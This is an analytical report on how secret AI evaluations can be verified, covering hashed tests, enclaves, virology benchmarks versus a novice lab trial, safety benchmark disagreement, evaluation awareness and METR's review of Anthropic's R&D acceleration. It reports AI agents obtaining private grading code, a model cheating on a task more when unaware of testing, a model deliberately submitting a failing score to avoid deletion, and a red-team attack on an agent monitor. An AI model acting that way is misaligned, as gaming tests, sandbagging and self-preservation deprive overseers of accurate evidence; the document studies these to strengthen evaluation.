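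They are also slow. Schnabl and colleagues describe one of the 2024 proposals as "orders of magnitude slower" than their own enclave but give no exact figure. If a proof made the computation 1,000 times slower, a one-hour evaluation would take about six weeks.

### What an evaluator gains by publishing a hash first

An evaluator can easily publish a hash of its secret test before using it. If someone later questions the result, the evaluator shows the test to an auditor, who recomputes the hash. A match proves that the evaluator did not alter the questions or answers after seeing the scores.

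The evaluator should add a long random string to the test before hashing it. Otherwise, outsiders may be able to guess the contents of a short file and confirm the guess by comparing hashes. An answer key for ten multiple-choice questions with four options each has only about a million possible versions (4¹⁰), and a laptop could hash them all within seconds.

Hashes would also have helped in the dispute over o3's FrontierMath score, because OpenAI and Epoch may have used different sets of problems. If each had published a hash of its problem set with its score, readers would have known whether the sets were identical.

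An evaluator can also hash each question separately, with its own random string, and publish all the hashes. An auditor can then choose questions at random and ask to see only those, which keeps the rest of the test secret. The evaluator could not swap bad questions for good ones after learning which the auditor had picked. With 59 questions, for instance, the auditor could estimate the error rate as described for FrontierMath.

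A hash does not show that the evaluator ran the test or that the questions are good. An evaluator could also publish hashes of 27 tests and later reveal only the one with the most convenient result, much as developers selected scores on Chatbot Arena. To prevent this, the evaluator has to announce in advance which test will count. An enclave can show which test produced a score by hashing the test it runs and signing that hash together with the result, as in *Attestable Audits*.

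### Keeping the test secret from the model

In July 2026, AI agents under test obtained private grading code, so an evaluator also has to keep its secrets from the model itself. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help. They suggest that if a model tried to change its weights or the software around it, the hashes would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once.

That would require more than the attestation they describe, which measures software as it loads. They warn that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the chip signed the report. A model that found a flaw in the running software might do the same. The system would need to keep checking the software during the test, and even then a model could read a file of answers without changing anything the hashes cover.

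It is safer to keep the answers and grading code off the machine where the model runs. AVERI could do this because its staff graded the responses elsewhere. An agent completing a long task on a computer needs tools and files, so the evaluator must decide which parts of the test the agent can access.

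## Whether biological-risk scores predict what people can do in a laboratory

An enclave can show that a secret test ran as described, but not whether a high score means the model could help someone do harm. The best evidence on this comes from biology. Leading models outperform experts on many biology questions, which people often take as a sign that the models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In 2025, researchers tested that assumption by having 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks, about half of them with advice from AI models.

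### What the Virology Capabilities Test asks

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model solves practical problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which require images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model evaluated on part of the test, says that the VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material. The test covers knowledge that would be useful to someone making a biological weapon, but it does not measure whether a model could guide that person through the whole process.

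The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is private to prevent misuse and contamination. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave participants questions from eight sets, including the VCT. A few participants found the full text of questions from the two public sets online.

Each VCT question comes with a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Lists in this kind of test have four to ten statements, so a random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right on the shortest lists and a 1 in 1,024 chance on the longest. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet but not AI or colleagues, scored 22.2%.

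Zhang, Knight and colleagues also gave 60 VCT questions to ten people, mostly from fields such as English and psychology, with up to an hour and a half for each. Without AI they scored 5.1%. With models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, they scored 27.7%, higher than the experts' score.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes these differences look larger. Suppose that every question had six statements and that people judged each statement independently. The scores would then correspond to the following success rates on single statements:

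| Who answered | Questions fully correct | Single statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 5.1% | 61% |
| Experts without AI | 22.2% | 78% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 81% |

By this calculation, novices judged about four statements in five correctly with AI, up from about three in five without it, and this raised their score more than fivefold. Whether that improvement matters in a laboratory depends on whether one wrong judgement ruins an experiment.

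Outsiders can work this out because the format is public, but they cannot check the answer key. The experts' low score could mean the questions are very hard or experts dispute some of the answers.

### What evaluators should disclose and may withhold

Most people who rely on a VCT score will never see the questions, so they depend on the evaluator's report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, with 28 criteria in six groups. The Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute has published more general advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

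| Subject | STREAM | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Their number and format, and one example with dangerous details blacked out | How the evaluator created and validated the set, and possibly some invented examples |
| Meaning of a score | Which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent | The purpose of the test and the uses it should inform |
| Model | The exact version, its safeguards and how the evaluator drew out its abilities | The version, settings and prompts |
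| Uncertainty | Error margins and the number of runs | Confidence intervals in almost every case |
| Possible bias | Notable disagreements over what the results mean | The evaluator's relationship with the developer |
| What may stay secret | Sensitive details, if an independent body has seen them | Dangerous content, methods of attack, and questions that developers could train on |

STREAM is stricter about secrecy than the Canadian guidance. A developer can leave sensitive details out of its report without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. Several developers already share such details with outside organisations, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three model reports with STREAM. The Canadian guidance distinguishes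 between the general public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need to know about weaknesses to fix them, but it does not require anyone to vouch for details withheld from the public.

STREAM also asks developers to say whether they chose their danger thresholds before running the test. In one of its invented examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has those skills. A reader who knew only the score might assume that high and low scores were equally informative.

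Simple disclosures, such as which questions a model answered, can prevent other mistakes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that the model answered only the text questions, on which experts scored 21.1%. STREAM requires this information because a score on the 107 questions without images may not match a score on all 279.

But McCaslin and colleagues assess only how well a test is reported, so a report on a badly flawed test can still earn full marks. Neither document requires evidence that earlier scores predicted what people could do with a model.

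### What the novices achieved

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that recruited people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

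The participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks were pipetting, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

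The main outcome was completing all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times.

Some secondary results favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), though it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one of the DNA task.

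After seeing how few participants finished the central tasks, Hong and colleagues decided to combine the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. This is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance would provide, but it suggests a modest benefit.

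### Why the test and the laboratory gave different answers

The VCT study and the laboratory trial used models of the same generation. AI multiplied novices' VCT scores by more than five, while the highest plausible effect in the laboratory was a factor of about 2.6. The two ratios measure different things, and the VCT figure comes from only ten people. Even so, a prediction that the laboratory gain would match the test gain would have been far too high.

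Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Before the results were known, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted a smaller effect, with rates of 27% and 12%. Those rates would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group and 9 in the internet group, but the actual numbers were 4 and 5.

The trial was so small that it would probably have missed a modest effect. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference, compared with 73% for a rise to about 17%. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people attempted something dangerous.

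Another possibility is that novices used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells could have helped with some problems. Experts write the test questions, and they know the technical terms and which details matter. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show techniques that are hard to describe. More practice with the models might help, but participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

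The models also gave bad advice. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers helped write the VCT, and the research institute RAND examined participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) explains that participants in the DNA task first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which needed no manual skill.

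Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 ordered materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those orders as correct. But many people had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 did. The success rate at the manual stage was therefore up to 41%, compared with 21% under the original count.

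If all 60 people had chosen the right DNA and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate probably overstates the effect of better advice, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the estimate weakens the view that a lack of manual skill explains nearly all the failures.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* also introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. This evidence makes it likely that today's models would help novices more than mid-2025 models would, but it again comes from tests on a computer rather than in a laboratory. As of early December 2026, no newer laboratory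 trial of comparable size appears to have been published.

Other features of the trial make its results hard to apply to a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, which made their work easier. But they could not study between sessions or ask other people for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

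Zhang, Knight and colleagues also found that AI made no clear difference on one computer-based task, a long virology design exercise. Novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the method, which may have removed the advantage of having a model find and explain it. An evaluation can therefore overstate a model's danger if it compares the model's users with people who lack a resource that a real attacker would have.

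### How to calculate predictive skill

A single trial can show that one expectation was wrong. To find out whether an evaluation is generally useful for prediction, an evaluator has to turn its scores into many forecasts and compare them with what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower is better. Predictive skill compares this with the score of a simple reference forecast:

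skill = 1 − (Brier score of the evaluation ÷ Brier score of the reference)

A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means that the reference did better.

Suppose an evaluator seals ten forecasts about whether novices using a model will complete particular laboratory tasks. The evaluator gave a probability of 70% to each of the three tasks the novices complete and 20% to each of the seven they don't. The Brier score is (3 × 0.3² + 7 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.055. A reference forecaster who always gave the base rate of 30% would score (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. The evaluation's skill is 1 − 0.055/0.21, or about 0.74.

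Ten cases are too few to trust this apparently excellent result. If one of the three events had not happened, the skill against the same reference would have fallen to 0.44. The result is also better than the evaluator's own probabilities imply. If those probabilities were exactly right, there would be only a 7% chance that all three of the likelier events would happen and none of the others. Over many such sets of forecasts, the skill would settle at about 0.24. An evaluator with that much skill would need roughly 120 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of showing that it beats the base rate.

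The same formula can be used to score the experts' predictions about the trial. Applying their predicted rates of 27% and 12% to each participant gives a Brier score of 0.081. A forecaster who assumed AI would make no difference and gave everyone 12% would have scored 0.059. The experts' prediction of a large benefit therefore had a skill of −0.37. All 153 participants' results bear on the same prediction about the same generation of models, so they are not separate tests of the experts' judgement.

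An outsider can do all this without seeing the test questions, as researchers did with SAT scores and college grades. The evaluator only has to define success and publish its forecasts, or a hash of them, before the trial. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success in the virus task after the trial, though before they knew which results belonged to which group.

### Which outcomes could stand in for a catastrophe

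An AI-assisted biological attack is the outcome that matters most, but whether one occurs would reveal little about how well an evaluation predicts risk. Suppose one evaluation implies a 1% chance of such an attack each year and another implies 0.1%. The probability of ten years without an attack would be about 90% under the first and 99% under the second, so a decade without an attack would barely help to decide which was right. A high score might also lead the developer to add safeguards that prevent an attack, which would make a correct warning look like a false alarm. If an attack did occur, investigators might not be able to tell whether AI had made the difference.

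Evaluators therefore need outcomes that are harmless, fairly common and closely related to the danger. Only nine of the 153 people in the trial completed the whole sequence, which is too few for this purpose. Growing cells was a much more informative outcome because more than half of the participants succeeded. Evaluators could also measure whether a novice orders the right materials, how many days a step takes, and whether following a model's instructions exactly produces the expected result.

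Collecting enough cases would be expensive. Forecasts for ten models on twelve tasks would give 120 cases, although cases involving the same model are not fully independent. Ten AI groups and one comparison group, each as large as those in the trial, would require about 850 people. Single-session tasks would reduce the cost, but they would not test whether people can keep an experiment going for weeks. Some of the ten models might also be obsolete by the end of the study.

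Success at harmless laboratory tasks would not prove that someone could make a weapon. But if an evaluation's scores could not predict which models help people grow ordinary cells, there would be little reason to trust them as predictors for harder tasks.

### Whether safety benchmarks agree with each other

An evaluator without data on outcomes can still check whether tests of similar dangers give similar results. Two studies did this for tests of how models behave, such as whether they comply with harmful requests. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, which would not prove that the tests predict harm, since they could share a flaw. Two tests whose rankings of models are uncorrelated cannot both predict the same outcome very well, because at most one of them can have a correlation above 0.71 with it.

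In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave 13 open models the prompts from five benchmarks whose categories of harm all came from AI companies' usage policies. They then graded every response with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. For one set of prompts, the benchmark's own method, which treats almost any answer as unsafe, labelled about 97% of the responses unsafe. Another benchmark's method, which requires specific harmful details, labelled only 12% of the same responses unsafe.

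Changing the scoring method generally altered the results more than changing the prompts, although the evidence for this was borderline with so few models. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks, but the order in the middle was unstable, and one model adapted for finance moved by as many as nine places. The benchmarks gave fairly consistent results for concrete harms such as fraud, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate.

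These results strongly support publishing the scoring rule of a secret test, which Truong and colleagues were unclear about. An evaluator that hid both the questions and the rule could report either 97% or 12% for the same model, and readers could not tell why.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.690 on F1, R-Judge's main score, which is higher than five of the 21 models. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. If a share π of the records is unsafe, the program scores 2π / (1 + π), and in R-Judge π is 0.527. Anyone who knows the formula and π can find this weakness without reading the records.

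Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but was the worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge. These benchmarks test different behaviour, so they need not agree, but a developer can change which model looks safest by choosing which one to report as "the safety score". AgentHarm's score also does not distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, and the second may become dangerous once it is more capable.

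Wang and colleagues also show how small samples can mislead. With seven models, AgentHarm and R-Judge's measure of recognising safe records had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between the two kinds of safety, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. They found the closest agreement between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. Those two tests measure similar behaviour, so this supports the narrow claim that both detect willingness to help with harmful requests, but not a broader claim about safety.

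### When a model suspects that it is being tested

Forecasts from a test also depend on the model behaving the same way in use, and models are getting better at recognising tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in use.

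Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for signs that awareness of being tested affected what a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did. It found a link between this awareness and a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Nobody can correct a score for this effect without knowing its direction and size.

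*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which reports a small experiment by another forum author, suggests that the effect can be large. The author gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. It cheated 34% of the time with the original instructions and 7% of the time after the author added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task, but it shows how an evaluation that predicted one model's behaviour well could fail for the next one.

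Keeping the questions secret does not stop a model from recognising a test by its form. A description of a failed experiment followed by ten statements to mark true or false looks like an exam, even to a model that has never seen it. In a test of knowledge, the main danger is that the model deliberately does badly. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. If a model did this on a biology test, its low score would not rule out a dangerous ability. Yet STREAM's example treats only one conclusion as well supported, which is that a low score does rule one out.

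Evaluators cannot rely on a model's outputs to show whether it has detected a test. In UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6's outputs disclosed awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor, IAPS reports. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. To check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, an evaluator can run the same secret questions in several forms, for instance as an exam and as a request from a confused student, and publish the difference in scores. Laboratory trials have an advantage here, since participants in the novice trial asked the models real questions whose answers they needed for their next experiment.

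## What METR could check in Anthropic's confidential evidence

A developer can keep the evidence behind a whole risk assessment confidential and let an outside evaluator examine it on the public's behalf. Anthropic did this in 2026, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

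### What Anthropic claimed in August

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models help to build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

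Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that its Claude models wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

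### What METR saw, and for how long

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team's effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, or a little over six person-months in total. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied records of benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

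Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which also includes measurements from several stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but Brinsa says that the access exceeded METR's expectations and that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

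METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It could check whether Anthropic's records agreed with one another and whether the company's conclusions followed from them, but it did not produce its own scores for those models. METR would have noticed an incorrect score only if it conflicted with another record or with what someone said in an interview.

An evaluator that tests a system directly depends less on the company's records. METR's *Updates* lists an exercise in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses.

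METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The acceleration estimate does not depend on this check, but without it, a company's promise to put more effort into safety is hard to verify.

### How METR estimated the acceleration

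The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the best scores rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 would mean, for example, that scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it.

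Bot Mutiny gives METR's results:

| What METR estimated | Result, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Growth in AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement on well-specified tasks | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

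The choice of method matters because a ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

Readers can see how the confidential data improved this estimate. METR dated each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, and included unreleased models. These internal models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue this.

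METR is less certain about the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably helped start it in late 2025.

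A benchmark index also leaves out much of what matters. METR's estimate covers clearly specified tasks, and METR calls the link to wider real-world ability uncertain. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum. AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

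### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR published its opinion of the August report on the same day as its own estimate. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

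Part of the disagreement concerns the words "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR used the private report's figures to calculate the acceleration implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Although 1.97 is less than 2, no available measurement is precise enough to distinguish them. Someone who read only the public report would have thought the company was safely below the threshold, not right at it as the private report showed.

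METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, published in February. In a review that May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey revealed little about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and its own earlier research had shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic changed the threshold between the two reports, so METR did not judge them against quite the same standard.

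*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately comment on the November findings. Its clearest response came in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold. Earlier that week, it had said in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Cotra notes. The company based the new statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

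Either an observed or an expected doubling is enough to meet the policy's threshold, so Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that METR was right about the July models. It is unclear whether METR's report influenced the decision, since Anthropic had already said that the threshold was near.

### Who decided what to remove

Anthropic could remove any non-public information without METR's agreement. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what it removed. METR could also state its main conclusions about risk freely.

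METR used these rights to disclose that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but that it could not describe some of them clearly without revealing what was redacted.

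Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a competitor that knew which improvements had worked and what was slowing Anthropic down would know better where to spend its money. If the danger is that AI progress is too fast, speeding up other developers would also increase that danger.

However, the same information would help the public judge whether the acceleration will continue, and Anthropic alone decided which consideration mattered more. The company was also preparing to sell shares, so it had commercial reasons for secrecy. Nothing suggests that it removed evidence to avoid embarrassment, but the public has only METR's description of what was removed. METR may criticise redactions, though it acknowledges that doing so could affect its future access to companies.

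METR's other reviews in 2026 had different terms:

| Review | What METR examined | What METR reported about secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research at Anthropic, May | The February report and some internal evidence from other projects | It did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave evidence out |
| AI agents inside four companies, February to March | The risk that agents used within the companies could escape control | Apart from stated exceptions, no further redactions mattered to its conclusions |
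| Misaligned behaviour at Anthropic, October | Only the internal version of the August report | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it, but did neither |
| Automated research at Anthropic, November | The private August report, extensive internal data and interviews | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |

The details of the May review come from METR, and those about the four companies come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Other details come from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The October review had no redactions, but its reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have stopped its publication. The November report has many more redactions, partly because METR saw much more that Anthropic wanted to protect. The number of redactions is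 therefore a poor measure of how open a company has been.

### What a reader can still infer

A reader can inspect the AECI trend and argue about METR's choice of method. METR's overall estimate of about 2 is close to the index's 1.9, so the redacted evidence evidently did not move its estimate far from that trend. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. The redacted evidence may therefore have left the question open, even if it was the most informative evidence available.

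The claim about AI's role is harder to assess because, as Cotra points out, METR's reasons for thinking that AI is mainly responsible for the continued acceleration are redacted. A reader has to treat this finding as expert testimony and ask how likely METR would be to reach it if it were false. Suppose a reader starts with even odds and thinks METR would reach this conclusion 80% of the time if it were true. The reader should then become 80% confident if METR would also reach it 20% of the time when it was false, but only about 62% confident if that figure is 50%. Publishing the evidence would let other experts look for mistakes and estimate that figure more precisely.

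The redactions also limit what others can build on the report. Cotra estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double the overall rate of progress. Progress comes partly from more computing power, which did not start growing faster, so she reasons that improvements in software would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Researchers need both labour and computing power to find such improvements. If the two are equally important, the output of research grows with the square root of labour:

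research output ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Doubling or tripling output without extra computing power then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and later ones take more work. She calls the figure very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

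The calculation depends heavily on how much a shortage of computing power limits researchers. If labour contributed only a third of the output, doubling output would take eight times as much labour, and tripling it would take 27 times as much. METR saw Anthropic's data on bottlenecks, but the public did not, so outsiders have to assume a figure for labour's contribution.

Anthropic could reduce the problem by promising to release the redacted passages after a year or two, since details of how to speed up AI research lose their commercial value as competitors catch up. It could also publish a hash of the unredacted report today, so that anyone could later check that the released text is the original. A delayed release would not help with decisions that governments have to make in the meantime. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic,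 and he thinks lawmakers should ask for METR's full report.

### What outsiders can do with a public safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety argument that outsiders can read in full. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) covers scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It describes five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of whether it understands its own situation. Phuong and colleagues argue that a model that fails these tests almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming in real use. They found no worrying level of either ability in the leading models of the time.

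A critic without confidential access can look for gaps in this argument, such as a way for a model to do harm without any of the abilities tested. But the critic cannot determine whether the testers drew out everything the model could do, or whether the company uses its models internally in ways unlike the tests. METR, by contrast, could examine internal data at Anthropic that the public had not seen, but the public could not examine much of the reasoning METR based on that data.

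### How to describe an evaluator's access

An independent assessment can range from an afternoon with a chatbot to months inside a company. AVERI, the institute that later tested Google's model in an enclave, proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They range from time-limited audits of a particular system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

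METR's assessment of Anthropic was well short of the top of that scale. It lasted eleven weeks and relied on data and interviews that the company provided. After reviewing another Anthropic report in 2025, METR had said that its own review practices at the time would not be robust to a developer trying to game them. To resist deception, an auditor would need to take its own measurements or draw records directly from the company's systems without letting staff select them.

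Charnock and colleagues, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), separate access to the model, information about it, and the time available. They then define three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs | Minimal |
| AL2 | The evaluator has some access beyond that | Substantial |
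| AL3 | The evaluator can examine the model's internal workings | Comprehensive |

Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for tests of dangerous abilities. In other kinds of review, a single level can mislead, as METR's assessment shows. METR had extensive information and plenty of time compared with most outside evaluators, but it had no access to the unreleased models. Readers would learn more from a description of each kind of access than from a label such as AL2.

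More access also creates more security risks, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets becomes a target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they did not reach sensitive information in either case. A developer can reasonably ask how an evaluator protects its data, but can also use security as an excuse to withhold evidence.

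Staufer and colleagues propose a standard summary of an evaluation's circumstances in *Audit Cards* (2025). They found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. An audit card would cover six subjects, and METR's assessment provides much of what it would need:

| Subject | What a card for METR's assessment could state |
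|---|---|
| Who the auditor is | A non-profit that takes no payment from Anthropic |
| Scope | How fast Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks, and how much of the acceleration is due to AI |
| Method | Growth in AECI, with other methods and evidence partly redacted |
| Access | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, but no use of unreleased models |
| Integrity of the process | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and dropped one planned check |
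| Review | A colleague reviewed the work of a team member with a conflict of interest |

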